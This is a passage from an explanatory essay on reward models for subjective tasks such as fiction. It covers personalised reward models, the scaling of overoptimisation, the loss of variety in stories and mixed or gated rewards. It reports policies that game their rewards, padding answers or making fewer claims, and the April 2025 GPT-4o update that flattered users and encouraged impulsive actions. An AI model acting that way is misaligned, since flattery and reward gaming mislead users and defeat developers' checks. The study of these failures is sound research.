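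A developer must also decide what to do with the spread. For medical advice, subtracting some of it from the average may be sensible, so that the policy avoids answers that some people would find terrible. In fiction, the same rule would steer the policy towards competent stories like C and away from anything that half the readers might love.

### Scoring several qualities separately

Another option is to score each quality separately and then combine the scores. Say poem A gets 4 for humour and 2 for craft, and poem B gets 2 and 4. A reader who gives humour 70% of the weight would score A at 3.4 and B at 2.6. Those scores would be reversed for a reader who gives craft 70%. With equal weights, the poems tie. But someone has to label each quality and choose the weights.

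Choosing good weights seems hard. ArmoRM estimates separate ratings, such as helpfulness and verbosity, and weights them according to the prompt. Nvidia's Nemotron-4-340B-Reward predicts the five qualities that HelpSteer2's annotators scored. In the comparison by Liu and colleagues, ArmoRM predicted 60.6% of Chatbot Arena votes and Nemotron predicted 59.3%, well below the scalar model's 68.3%. The comparison shows no sign of a benefit from separate scores, but it doesn't rule one out, because the models had different training data.

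Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Preference learning in shades of gray*, took the cheaper approach of adding four measured features to an ordinary reward model:

reward = text score + weighted features + interactions between text and features.

The features are the response's length, its toxicity, whether it refuses the request, and how similar it is to the prompt. Adding them improved all ten language models tested on HH-RLHF, which mixes helpfulness and harmlessness labels. The best model reached an AUC of 0.84, while none had reached 0.74 from the text alone. However, refusals and toxicity matter a great deal when judging harmlessness but help little when judging which of two poems is better.

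### Learning one reader's taste

If readers weigh qualities differently, a reward model could learn each reader's weights. In *P-GenRM*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) built a generative reward model that uses three of a person's past choices to judge a new pair of responses. It describes the person's likely tastes, writes weighted criteria for the current request, and scores each response. The criteria can change with the situation. For example, the model gave specific, practical help the most weight when one user asked for music recommendations, and added a criterion for philosophical openness when the same user asked about moral responsibility.

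The model first learns to imitate evaluations that o3 wrote with access to each person's past choices and stated preferences. During reinforcement learning, it then receives 1 point for scoring the preferred response higher and up to half a point for an analysis that covers what the person cares about. The last stage adds increasingly difficult pairs.

Zhang and colleagues tested the model on choices by 131 Chatbot Arena users and 720 participants in the PRISM study. The table gives results for models with 8 billion parameters.

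| Model | Arena users (%) | PRISM participants (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained judge, no personal information | 56.4 | 52.0 |
| Untrained judge, with past choices | 58.5 | 56.2 |
| Shared scalar model | 67.2 | 63.3 |
| P-GenRM | 72.7 | 65.3 |
| P-GenRM, with repeated judgments and similar users | 75.9 | 68.1 |

P-GenRM beat the shared scalar model by 5.5 points on the Arena users and 2.0 on PRISM. With 70 billion parameters, the leads were 2.3 and 2.8 points. P-GenRM also writes out its reasoning, so personal information may not account for all of the gain. But a person's own choices clearly mattered, because accuracy fell to 66.9% on Arena and 57.7% on PRISM when the model judged each pair using only the past choices of eight similar people.

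Earlier work on PRISM had found almost no benefit from personal information. The results may differ partly because this benchmark selects cases where personal taste is likely to matter, so the gain for ordinary users could be smaller. The past choices can also come from earlier in the same conversation, so they may reflect what the person wants at that moment as well as any lasting taste.

For Arena users, the personalized model needed three past choices from a user to be more accurate than the shared model, so it doesn't help new users at first. Its accuracy was 59.8% with one choice, 64.6% with two, 72.7% with three and 72.5% with four.

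P-GenRM averages several judgments based on the person's own history, averages several more based on similar people's histories, and adds the two averages to get its final score. The best version used 16 judgments from the person's history and 8 from similar people's. But 32 judgments based on the person's history alone were almost as accurate on the Arena users (75.6%), so most of the extra accuracy came from reducing noise in the model's judgments. Using 16 similar people instead of 8 lowered accuracy to 72.6%, presumably because the additional people were less similar.

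Two methods that model different kinds of user without writing any reasoning did worse than the shared model. Variational Preference Learning, which infers a hidden description of each user from a few choices, scored 58.1% on the Arena users. PAL, which treats each user as a blend of typical tastes, scored 57.3%. Allowing for differences between people doesn't help if the model can't estimate them well.

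Personal models may still be fairer to people with unusual tastes. Zhang and colleagues sorted PRISM participants into groups with similar preferences and gave every group equal weight, whatever its size. The accuracy of a 70-billion-parameter shared model fell from 63.4% to 60.6%, while P-GenRM's hardly changed. The groups came from P-GenRM's analysis of the participants, which may have favoured P-GenRM.

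P-GenRM took 14 minutes on eight GPUs to judge the whole Arena test set, and 23 minutes with the extra judgments. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a scalar model would be faster.

A more serious problem is that a personal model can learn to reward flattery. Suppose a person usually prefers answers that agree with their politics, and the model infers a weight of 30 for agreement and 20 for accuracy. A false answer that agrees with the person would then score higher than a true one that doesn't. The benchmark wouldn't reveal the problem, because it treats the person's choice as the right answer, so predicting that they will pick the flattering response counts as a success. The risk is smaller for fiction, where pleasing the reader is much of the purpose. For advice or news, a developer would need to check the facts separately and keep the personal score from overriding that check.

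### Which problem does each model solve?

Each of these models supplies something that a single score lacks, so the best choice depends on why the single score is failing.

| Problem | What can help | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| The reward model's own verdicts vary at random | Repeated judgments | Several times the computation |
| Readers differ, and the model knows who is reading | A personal model | About three past choices from each reader |
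| Readers differ, and the model doesn't know who is reading | An average and a spread | Enough labels to show which responses divide people |
| Qualities conflict | Drafted criteria or separate scores | The right weight for each quality |
| The prompt doesn't show what the reader wants | A reference or past choices | A good example, or a record of the reader's choices |

None of these methods removes noise from the labels. Repeating judgments is the easiest improvement to add to a model that already writes out its reasoning, but it doesn't change the standards the model judges by.

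When a writing tool's audience is anonymous, past choices aren't available and a reference may discourage originality, so the developer usually has to choose between a scalar model and one that reasons. The story experiments suggest that this choice should depend on the number of labels. With a few thousand labels, a model that reasons could gain more than ten points over a scalar model, but with tens of thousands of votes from the intended readers, the gain might be only two or three.

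## Does a more accurate reward model train a better writer?

In most of the experiments so far, reward models chose between existing texts. A policy in training keeps writing new ones, increasingly of the kind the reward model scores highly. A reward model that ranks 80% of existing pairs correctly may still overrate many of the stories it rewards during training.

### The first measurements of overoptimisation

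In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how far this can go. Paying people to judge every version of a policy would have cost too much, so they used a 6-billion-parameter reward model instead. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and smaller reward models, called proxies, learned from the labels. They then optimised a policy against each proxy and checked the results with the gold model.

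The proxy's score kept rising, while the gold score rose, peaked and then fell. Let d be the square root of the policy's drift from its starting point (the KL divergence). The gain in the gold score followed one of two curves:

best-of-N: gain = d × (a − b × d)

reinforcement learning: gain = d × (a − b × log d)

Here a reflects how quickly quality improves at first, and b reflects how much the proxy's errors reduce that improvement as drift grows. Researchers have to estimate both from data. For best-of-N, the drift is log N − (N − 1)/N, so the curve shows how quality changes as N grows. The table uses a = 1 and b = 0.2 for illustration.

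| Responses to choose from (N) | Drift | Gain in gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.6 | 0.67 |
| 16 | 1.8 | 0.99 |
| 1,400 | 6.2 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 1.16 |

With these numbers, choosing among 60,000 responses gives a worse result than choosing among 1,400. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N curve using data for up to 1,000 responses, and it then predicted their results for up to 60,000.

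Simple noise in the proxy can't explain the fall. Suppose the proxy's score is true quality plus independent, normally distributed noise with a third of the variance of quality. Each extra point of proxy score then brings 0.75 points of quality on average, so quality still rises. For quality to fall, the policy must reach responses unlike those the proxy learned from. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the proxy may reward length even where extra words no longer help.

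Proxies trained on more labels led to higher gold scores and less overoptimisation, but the benefit of more labels grows slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove that the gain can't exceed roughly

σ × √(2 × min(K, log(p × M))),

where σ is the spread of quality among responses, K is the drift the developer allows, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the chance that a given response is relevant to a new prompt. If p is 1 and drift isn't the constraint, going from 10,000 to 100,000 comparisons raises the limit by about 12%, and going from 100,000 to a million raises it by about 10%.

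The experiments used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons, and the results fitted this square-root-of-a-logarithm curve closely. The fit remained good when random noise reversed a third of the labels. The prompts included plenty of code and mathematics, so slow returns from extra labels aren't limited to matters of taste. But the labels all came from one model with consistent preferences, and labels from a mixed group of readers might give even slower returns.

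### Why stories are more exposed

If a developer trains a policy on maths problems using a learned score, a program can still check the answers and show if accuracy starts to fall. With stories, the developer sees only the rising score. To find out whether the stories have improved, the developer needs new readers to judge them, because there is no gold model outside an experiment.

A policy can also easily produce the stylistic features that mislead reward models. In Yu and colleagues' test of misleading comparisons, RM-R1 chose the better response 47% of the time without a rubric, and another generative reward model did so 43% of the time, both slightly worse than guessing.

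Gao and colleagues point out that labels can differ from what people want, for instance when labellers choose an answer that only appears good. Even a perfect copy of the gold model wouldn't solve this problem, and their experiments can't measure it because the gold model's scores are correct by definition.

### Accuracy and teaching

A reward model's accuracy on a benchmark is a weak guide to how well it will train a policy, although developers usually choose reward models this way. *RewardBench 2* (2025) compares eight reward models whose benchmark scores ranged from 55.5 to 68.5. The policies trained with them all scored between 59.5 and 60.7. The best policy came from the reward model with the lowest benchmark score, but the policies' scores were so close that their order may be chance.

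The relationship is also weak for personal taste. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) ranked reward models by accuracy and by the quality of the policies they trained. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.03 for a benchmark based on Chatbot Arena users' choices, 0.14 for one based on PRISM and 0.37 for the paper's own. P-GenRM's lead in predicting the choices of Arena users and PRISM participants may therefore not carry over to training.

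A more accurate reward model doesn't necessarily train a better writer, partly because accuracy doesn't measure the size of the gaps between scores. A reward model that gives four stories 0.50, 0.51, 0.52 and 0.53 may have ranked them perfectly, but scores this close together provide only a weak training signal. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that the time a policy needs to improve by a given amount is at least proportional to V^(−1/3), where V is the variance of the scores its own responses receive. Cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 makes this minimum time ten times as long. In a simplified setting, they also prove that a perfectly accurate reward model can train a policy far more slowly than a very inaccurate one whose scores for the policy's likely responses are further apart. Their experiments with models of up to 8 billion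 parameters support the theory.

The best reward model also depends on the policy being trained. A reward model that has learned to tell competent stories from garbled ones might separate a weak writer's attempts well but give nearly the same score to everything a strong writer produces.

### Training story writers with AI judges

In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov tested whether accurate judges make good teachers of fiction. All their models came from the Qwen3 family and had one of three roles:

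- The reference, with 32 billion parameters, learned from 21,000 LitBench pairs and agreed with Reddit's voters on 79% of new pairs. It stayed fixed afterwards and took the place of human readers.
- The judges, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, learned to reproduce the reference's verdicts on human-written stories. At each size, one judge answered directly and another reasoned in writing first.
- The policies, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, learned to write stories that a judge preferred.

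The policies learned through direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes the preferred response in a pair more likely and the rejected one less likely without a numerical score. Each policy wrote new pairs of stories throughout training. A judge compared each pair in both orders, and the trainer dropped the pair if the two verdicts cancelled out.

On fixed pairs of human stories, the reasoning judges agreed with the reference more often than the direct judges did at every size. Training raised the accuracy of the 4B reasoning judge from 60.0% to 83.2%. But when the judges were used to train policies, the direct judges usually produced better ones. The table compares the policies at their best, using Elo ratings based on the reference's verdicts. A lead of 100 Elo means winning about 64% of comparisons.

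| Policy size | Judge size | Lead with the direct judge (Elo) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 4B | −35 | −134 to 49 |
| 1.7B | 4B | 113 | 43 to 176 |
| 4B | 0.6B | 41 | −32 to 104 |
| 4B | 1.7B | 145 | 104 to 239 |
| 4B | 4B | 135 | 49 to 241 |
| 4B | 8B | 41 | −67 to 143 |
| 4B | 14B | 269 | 128 to 488 |
| 8B | 4B | 302 | 158 to 573 |

Training with the direct judge produced the higher-rated policy in seven of the eight settings, and in five of them the interval excludes zero. The intervals are probably too narrow, because they don't account for differences between training runs.

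Some policies showed clear overoptimisation. Between steps 320 and 460 of one run with a 4B reasoning judge, the judge's Elo rating of the policy rose from 1,808 to 1,971, while the reference's rating fell from 803 to 502. With a fall that large, the reference would rate the earlier version higher about 85% of the time. Across the eight settings, policies trained by reasoning judges lost an average of 130 Elo between their peak and the end of training, compared with 60 for those trained by direct judges.

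Further training could make the same judge more accurate but worse at training a policy. A 4B reasoning judge agreed with the reference on 79.2% of fixed pairs after 250 steps of its own training and on 82.3% after 300 steps, but the 250-step version trained the better policy.

Raychev and colleagues suggest that, because training rewards a reasoning judge only for its verdict, the judge may learn arguments that lead to the right verdict on human stories but fail on new stories written by the policy. They didn't test this. Reward variance can't directly explain the result, because these policies learned from verdicts rather than scores.

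Larger judges generally trained better policies, even when the judge was larger than the policy. With a 4B policy, the average rating of a run's five best versions was 1,467 with a 4B direct judge, 1,513 with an 8B one and 1,630 with a 14B one. In a curve fitted to all the results, each doubling of a direct judge's size added about 136 Elo, enough to win 69% of comparisons, and each doubling of the policy's size added about 176. The gains from larger reasoning judges were less regular, and the 8B one did slightly better than the 14B one. The curve has six coefficients fitted to only 16 results, so it is less reliable for predicting other experiments than for describing this one.

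### How far to trust the reference

The improvement with size measures agreement with a single reference model, so it may not be the scaling that WorldPM failed to find with more forum data. Larger judges may simply be better at imitating the reference, a related 32B model. The reference also answers directly, so it may share tendencies with the direct judges that the reasoning judges lack. The direct judges learned by imitating labels and the reasoning judges by reinforcement learning, so the experiment doesn't show that reasoning itself caused the worse results.

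No people judged the stories, but another model, Qwen3-235B, compared 80 pairs written by the 4B policies at their peaks. It preferred the direct judge's policy in 42 pairs, 17 of 40 when the judges had 4 billion parameters and 25 of 40 when they had 14 billion. If its preferences had matched the reference's, the leads of 135 and 269 Elo would have predicted about 60 wins. Most of the direct judges' advantage may therefore be specific to the reference.

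The evidence is stronger for a gap between a judge's accuracy and how well it trains a policy, because both were measured against the same reference. By that reference, the reasoning judges were better at judging human stories but usually worse at training a policy.

A high rating didn't guarantee variety either. At its peak, a 4B policy trained with a 4B direct judge began 94% of its stories with the same line.

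### Preference training and variety

A reward model scores one story at a time, so the score doesn't fall when the policy gives every user the same story. Training on these scores can therefore reduce variety even if the reward model is completely accurate. With a penalty, weighted by β, for drifting from the original model, the policy that maximises the penalised reward multiplies each response's original probability by e^(score/β) and rescales the results to add up to 1.

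Suppose a policy is equally likely to write each of three stories, which score 1.0, 0.8 and 0.5. Under the Bradley–Terry model, readers prefer the second story to the first 45% of the time. But if β is 0.1, the trained policy will write the first story 88% of the time, the second 12% and the third less than 1%.

In *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) show how repetitive stories from finished models can be. They collected 20,000 stories from four models by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the Allen Institute for AI, using simple prompts such as "Write a story." A lighthouse appeared in 51.2% of the stories and a character called Elias in 26.5%. At least one of 11 words, including these two, appeared in 88.3%.

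The Allen Institute publishes the training data for its Olmo models, so Hamilton and Mimno could look there for the source of the habit. The 11 words appeared in 3.0% of the stories the model learned to imitate, 8.0% of the preferred stories in its preference pairs and 10.9% of the stories used in reinforcement learning. Preference data may have contributed to the habit, but this is only an association. The words were also much rarer in all three sets than in the stories the model wrote.

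In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) measured the variety of Olmo 3 models' responses after each stage of training. They generated 16 responses to each prompt and estimated how many were effectively different. For story prompts, this number fell from 6.9 in the original model to about 2.6 in the finished ones. An AI judge still preferred the finished models' stories more than 97% of the time, so individual stories apparently improved as variety shrank.

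Preference training was not the main cause, at least on average over 15 tasks. The table shows how much of the original model's variety each stage removed or restored in two versions of Olmo 3.

| Version | Imitating examples | Preference training (DPO) | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62% | −4% | +4% | 38% |
| Instruct | −38% | −23% | −5% | 34% |

The Think version imitated examples from only two other models, which probably explains why it lost variety early. Preference training then had little variety left to remove. The Instruct version learned from a broader set of examples and lost much more variety during preference training.

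Preference training also clearly reduced variety of style in fiction. In *Narrative Flattening* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), larger Olmo models continued stories from *The New Yorker*. The variation in style between their continuations was 6.03 times that of the human originals before any of these stages, 0.84 times after imitation and 0.49 times after preference training. The first figure is hardly a target, since the model's style at that point varied far more than that of any group of human writers.

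The stories also became calmer. Sentences expressing conflict fell from about 20% of the human endings to 7.5% of the finished model's, while neutral sentences rose from 29% to 45%. The model continued magazine fiction, workshop stories and amateur stories in nearly the same style, so the professional stories changed most. These results suggest that preference training makes fiction less like the writing that expert editors select, though Li and colleagues didn't ask readers whether they minded the changes.

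### Sycophancy in GPT-4o

The best-documented failure of a subjective reward in a widely used product came on 24 and 25 April 2025, when OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, too eager to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

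OpenAI trains its models on a combination of reward signals. This update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. In its early assessment, OpenAI said the update's changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It said the user ratings probably made the problem worse, because they can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI didn't isolate the effect of the ratings, and other changes, including one to the model's memory of users, may have contributed.

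OpenAI's checks before release failed to stop the update. The new model did well on standard evaluations, but none of the evaluations OpenAI used to approve releases measured sycophancy. Users in a small trial seemed to like the model. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the positive results from users, a decision it later called wrong. On 27 April, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. The next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

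The user trial was a poor safeguard because it measured much the same thing as the new reward, which was whether people liked an answer at the time. In its first statement on the problem, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. Thumbs-up ratings are the kind of plentiful, natural record of people's choices that WorldPM recommends learning from. They may predict very accurately what users will approve of next but still be a bad guide to what helps them.

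### Which remedies have evidence?

The most direct remedy is to collect new labels on the policy's latest responses and retrain the reward model. Gao and colleagues calculate that dividing reinforcement learning into k rounds, with new labels for each, would raise the final gold score by b × d × log k. If b is 0.2 and d is 3, four rounds would add 0.83 standard deviations. They didn't test this calculation, which assumes that a and b stay the same in every round and that the distances d add up. Scoring new stories without collecting new labels isn't enough to prevent overoptimisation. Raychev and colleagues' judges scored new stories throughout training but were never retrained on new labels for them, and some of the policies still overoptimised.

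There is better evidence for stopping training earlier. The policy whose rating from the reference fell from 803 to 502 would have stayed at 803 if training had ended at step 320. A stronger penalty for drift doesn't necessarily work better than stopping early. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the gold score depended only on how far the policy had drifted, whatever the penalty. In Raychev and colleagues' experiments, the policy peaked at about 380 Elo with the strongest penalty and reached 1,122 with the weakest. Aouad and colleagues recommend letting the drift limit grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so that a developer with more labels trains for longer. But to find the best moment to stop, a developer needs a measure of quality that the policy isn't training on. For fiction, that means paying readers to compare writing from saved versions of the policy.

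Another approach is to combine several reward models, so that a story has to score well with all of them. Aouad and colleagues cite two studies that found some benefit. One, by Eisenstein and colleagues, concluded that ensembles reduce reward hacking without eliminating it. Like repeated judgments by a single model, combined scores can't correct shared mistakes, and reward models trained on the same labels are likely to share some.

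Training on preference pairs without a separate reward model also leads to overoptimisation. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) finds that methods such as DPO follow the same curve as reinforcement learning when quality is measured by GPT-4's preferences. Correcting for length didn't prevent overoptimisation and may have made it worse.

None of these remedies is designed to preserve variety, but Li and colleagues describe two methods from 2025 that are. Lanchantin and colleagues choose preference pairs in which the preferred response is good but unusual, and Chung and colleagues change the DPO formula to favour responses that differ from the rest. Li and colleagues object that such methods reward differences in wording or overall meaning without specifying which kinds of variation make fiction better.

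Training on a wider range of examples can restore some variety. The Instruct version of Olmo 3 began as a copy of the Think version after its first training stage, by which point most of the variety was gone. Karouzos and colleagues found that training this copy on examples from more sources recovered a median of 40% of the loss. Turning off the Think version's written reasoning recovered almost none, although its stories became slightly more varied.

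## What is left for reward models when rules, retrieval and references score the rest?

Policies can exploit learned scores, so developers have good reason to use them sparingly. The technical reports for their models show where they still rely on these scores.

### How working systems divide the job

When the Chinese company DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, it scored responses with rules wherever it could because rules are hard to manipulate. Programs checked the final answers to maths problems and ran code on test cases. When a question had a known answer that could be worded in many ways, a reward model checked whether the response matched it. For creative writing, the reward model scored the response without a reference answer.

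So even then the reward model had two uses, and only the second involved taste. DeepSeek built it from an early version of V3 and, to make it harder to exploit, trained it on preference data that included the reasoning behind each score. For open-ended questions, DeepSeek also had V3 judge responses several times and take a vote. On RewardBench, voting across six verdicts raised V3's accuracy on reasoning from 84.3% to 89.2% but left its accuracy on ordinary chat at 96.9%.

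Five reports from 2026 describe newer systems: the *Kimi K2.5 Technical Report* from Moonshot, *GLM-5* from Z.ai, *Step 3.5 Flash* from StepFun, *DeepSeek-V4*, and *Cross-Domain Hybrid OPD for Generalizable Search Agents*, which covers the search agent in Tencent's Yuanbao assistant.

| System | Tasks with a checkable answer | Open-ended tasks |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | Rules and tests, plus a reward model that compares free-form answers with a reference | The same reward model, without a reference |
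| Kimi K2.5 | Rules, in many settings with a generative reward model on top | Generative reward models with several rubrics |
| GLM-5 | Judge models or test systems that return right or wrong | A blend of rules, scoring models and generative reward models |
| Step 3.5 Flash | Rules for logic, code and instructions, and learned verifiers for maths and science | A generative reward model that compares each response with a fixed reference |
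| Yuanbao search agent | Exact matching, code tests, and learned models that compare answers with a reference | A Bradley–Terry model for search answers |
| DeepSeek-V4 | Rules and tests | The policy itself, marking against rubrics |

All six systems use rules where a program can check the answer, and all use a learned judge somewhere. They differ most in the kind of judge. According to Z.ai, rules are precise but cover only what a program can express. Models that output a score directly are efficient and consistent but easier to exploit, while generative reward models are harder to exploit but less consistent. Z.ai combines all three so that each makes up for the others' weaknesses.

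DeepSeek has moved furthest from the classic reward model. For V4, it stopped training scalar reward models on large sets of human labels. Instead, it writes rubrics for tasks that are hard to verify and has the policy score responses against them. Reinforcement learning improves both the policy's judging and its writing. DeepSeek says this method needs only a small, varied set of human annotations and gives robust scores.

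Motwani and colleagues warn that naive training with the model itself as judge, or with any fixed reward model, leads to reward hacking. DeepSeek's judge isn't fixed, which may help, but a policy that judges its own work probably has the same blind spots when judging as when writing. For example, if it writes about lighthouses too often, it may also reward itself for doing so.

Closed labs publish less. In its account of the sycophantic GPT-4o update, OpenAI listed some of what it tries to reward: correct answers, helpfulness, safety, agreement with its written rules for model behaviour, and responses that users like. It said the choice and relative weight of these signals shape how the finished model behaves, but it didn't publish the weights.

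### Checking facts against documents

A retrieval-based reward is often the share of a response's claims that retrieved documents support. To score a short biography of Marie Curie, a language model first rewrites each claim so that it makes sense on its own. For example, "She won it again in 1911" becomes "Marie Curie won a second Nobel Prize in 1911." A program then turns each claim into a search query, and a language model checks whether the retrieved passages support the claim.

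A response with nine supported claims out of ten scores 0.9, but one consisting only of "Marie Curie was a scientist" scores 1.0. A policy trained on this score will learn to make fewer claims, since each additional claim could lower the score.

*Learning to Reason for Factuality* trained a reasoning model with online reinforcement learning. When the reward was only an automatic factuality score, the policy learned to write less detailed or less relevant answers. The researchers therefore rewarded detail and relevance as well as factuality. On six benchmarks of long factual answers, the share of false claims fell by an average of 23.1 percentage points, the answers became 23% more detailed, and overall helpfulness did not decline.

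A small bonus for detail can lift a detailed answer above a short one. If each response also gets 0.1 times the natural logarithm of one plus its number of supported claims, the detailed biography of Curie scores 0.9 + 0.23 = 1.13 and the one-line answer scores 1.0 + 0.07 = 1.07. But the bonus also rewards padding the answer with true facts that nobody asked for, so relevance has to count too. Relevance can't be checked against a document, so a person or a model has to judge what the user wanted to know.

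The checker's mistakes matter more when the reward requires every claim to pass than when it is the fraction of claims that pass. Suppose the checker wrongly rejects 5% of true claims. A perfectly accurate response with 20 claims would still average about 0.95 under the fractional reward. It would earn the all-or-nothing reward only 36% of the time (0.95²⁰), which would give the policy a strong incentive to write fewer claims.

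Retrieval is also less reliable when the documents are missing, outdated or wrong. A true claim about an obscure village may have no supporting page, so the policy learns to avoid the subject. A response can mislead even when every claim in it is true, for example by leaving out a side effect that a patient needed to know about.

Checking claims by search also takes much more work than checking a sum, which takes one comparison. If a policy writes eight responses to each prompt and each response contains 20 claims, scoring a single prompt takes 160 searches and 160 verdicts.

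Tencent's Yuanbao team trained a Bradley–Terry model on preference pairs to score search answers, as developers have long done for chat. The team did this even though its search agent retrieves documents, which might seem a natural source of reward. Two answers can draw on the same true facts and still differ in how well they serve the person who asked.

### Comparing a response with a reference

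References work best for short answers, but even these can be awkward to match. A program that checks for "1/2" needs extra rules to accept "0.5" or "one half". In StepFun's tests over 450 training steps, reported in *Step 3.5 Flash*, learned verifiers for maths and science gave results 2.0% better on average than a standard rule-based matcher.

The Yuanbao team trained similar models for maths, logic and science. Each reads a response and a reference answer and outputs a probability p that they mean the same thing. Its loss is

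−log p if they do, and −log(1 − p) if they don't.

Unlike a Bradley–Terry score, the output means something on its own. A p of 0.9 should indicate a match nine times in ten.

For longer answers, developers can break the reference into parts. In *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain* (2026), a language model extracts elements of content and style from a good answer once, before training begins, and rules then check each new response for them. The reward therefore takes little compute, and according to the paper, this method greatly reduces reward hacking because no learned model gives the score.

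Suppose the reference explains opportunity cost, and the extracted content includes the phrases "next best alternative" and "give up". If the rules look for exact phrases, a response that correctly explains the idea as "what you miss out on by choosing" would lose marks, while one that uses both phrases but gets the concept backwards would not. Looser matching would help with the first problem but make the second worse. Flattery doesn't raise the score under these rules, but the policy can still learn to include the right words.

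StepFun uses a reference differently. For tasks it can't verify, a generative reward model compares each response with a fixed reference response. Scores within a group are comparable because every response is judged against the same reference. However, if the verdict is only a win or a loss, the reference has to be about as good as the policy's own responses. Once the policy nearly always wins, nearly every response gets the same reward and the policy has little to learn from.

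Z.ai uses expert human responses as examples of style and quality. Its researchers observed that a policy trained only on model-written text drifts towards recognisable habits, and its answers are often wordy and formulaic. Good human examples counteract those habits. For stories, however, rewarding closeness to an example has the drawback already seen with POLAR, which gave a good answer a low score because it differed from the example.

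### Routing and weighted sums

A developer with several of these signals has to turn them into one reward. The simplest way is to route each task to a suitable scorer. *AgentOmnia* (2026), a system for training agents, uses labels on each task to determine whether its reward comes from rules, a rubric or both. It converts both kinds of reward to 0 or 1, so a response that barely satisfies the judge gets the same reward as an excellent one.

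Routing works well for an arithmetic problem or a poem, but badly when one response needs both a check for accuracy and a judgment of its writing. If the router sends a weekly business report to a judge of writing, the completion rate may go unchecked.

If we add up separate scores for correctness and style, a good mark for style can make up for a wrong answer. Suppose a child asks when the *Titanic* sank. Answer A gives the right year, 1912, in one dull sentence. Answer B tells a charming story but says 1921. A program checks the year, and a reward model scores the writing from 0 to 1.

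| | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| Fact check | 1 | 0 |
| Writing | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| Sum with 30% for the fact | 0.58 | 0.63 |
| Sum with 60% for the fact | 0.76 | 0.36 |
| Fact check × writing | 0.40 | 0 |

With 30% of the weight on the fact, training would favour the charming wrong answer. The right answer scores higher here if the fact gets more than a third of the weight. More than half would be enough for any pair of right and wrong answers, because the writing scores can't differ by more than 1.

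Real systems don't always put that much weight on the check. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) trains a model to predict how a computer environment will respond to an agent's actions. A language model scores each prediction from 1 to 5 on a rubric of five criteria, and the average is multiplied by 5 for a maximum of 25. Some tasks also have a program that returns 0 or 25. The rubric counts nine times as much as the program.

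With those weights, a prediction that fails the program's check but gets full marks from the judge scores 0.9 × 25 = 22.5. One that passes but averages 4 from the judge scores 0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × 25 = 20.5. The researchers describe the program as an objective anchor that effectively reduces reward hacking, and it may well do so, since the judge should also mark down many wrong predictions. But when the judge gives a wrong prediction high marks, the check's weight can be too small to rank it below one that passes.

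### Gates

The last row of the *Titanic* table is a gate, so a response gets no credit for style until it passes the check. Verma trained a search agent with a five-part reward, found that the policy exploited the linear sum, and replaced it with a reward gated on correctness. In one of his runs, the reward rose for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell.

Moonshot uses a gate to control length. Its researchers wanted Kimi K2.5 to reason more briefly without becoming less accurate, so they give each problem a length budget but enforce it only once the policy is solving that problem often enough:

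reward = 0 if average accuracy has reached the threshold and the response is over budget; otherwise, the usual reward.

Training alternates between phases with this rule and phases without it, so the policy keeps its ability to use long reasoning on hard problems. In the team's test on an earlier model, the method shortened output by 25% to 30% with a negligible effect on performance. A developer could reward charm the same way, only once the facts are reliably right, though charm is harder to measure than brevity.

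When a fact check gates the reward and every response in a group fails it, they all get zero, and the policy learns nothing about facts or style. Multiplying the fact-check score by the writing score gives a correct but very dull answer almost no reward. Using fact check × (1 + writing) avoids this, because any correct answer then gets at least 1. A strict gate also makes the checker's errors more harmful, since a single false alarm removes the whole reward for an excellent response.

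### Mixed rewards for writing

Creative writing needs both rules and a reward model whenever a customer sets requirements, such as a word limit. Developers have combined the two in several ways. For example, *Writer-R1* describes LongWriter-Zero, a model trained with separate rewards for quality, length and formatting.

*RLMR* (2025), short for reinforcement learning with mixed rewards, focuses on how to weight two rewards. One model scores the writing and another checks whether the text meets the requirements. GRPO encourages or discourages a response depending on whether it scores above or below its group's average, and a story that breaks a requirement can still score above the average despite a fixed penalty.

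Suppose four stories score 0.9, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.6 for writing, and the first is over the word limit. A penalty of 0.2 lowers its score to 0.7 and the group average to 0.65, so the story is still above average and training makes similar stories more likely. The penalty would have to be more than 0.27 to bring the story below average. If the other three stories had scored only 0.3 each, it would have to be more than 0.6. *RLMR* therefore adjusts the penalty for each group so that a story that breaks a requirement always scores below average.

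The method improved both instruction following and writing. Accuracy on IFEval, a test of following explicit instructions, rose from 83.36% to 86.65%, and experts preferred the trained model's writing in 72.75% of comparisons. This is good evidence that a developer can enforce requirements without making the prose worse. But a learned reward model still scores the writing, and enforcing a word limit doesn't make that model more accurate at scoring quality.

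*Writing-Zero* (2025) tries to improve the taste half instead. Its generative reward model writes out principles of good writing and compares each text with another from the same group, much as *Rewarding Creativity* does. The study reports steady improvement without first training the policy on example texts, and better resistance to reward hacking than with scalar reward models, which tend to encourage padding. The reward is still a model's opinion that no program can check, although the paper's title describes the method as bridging the gap to verifiable rewards.

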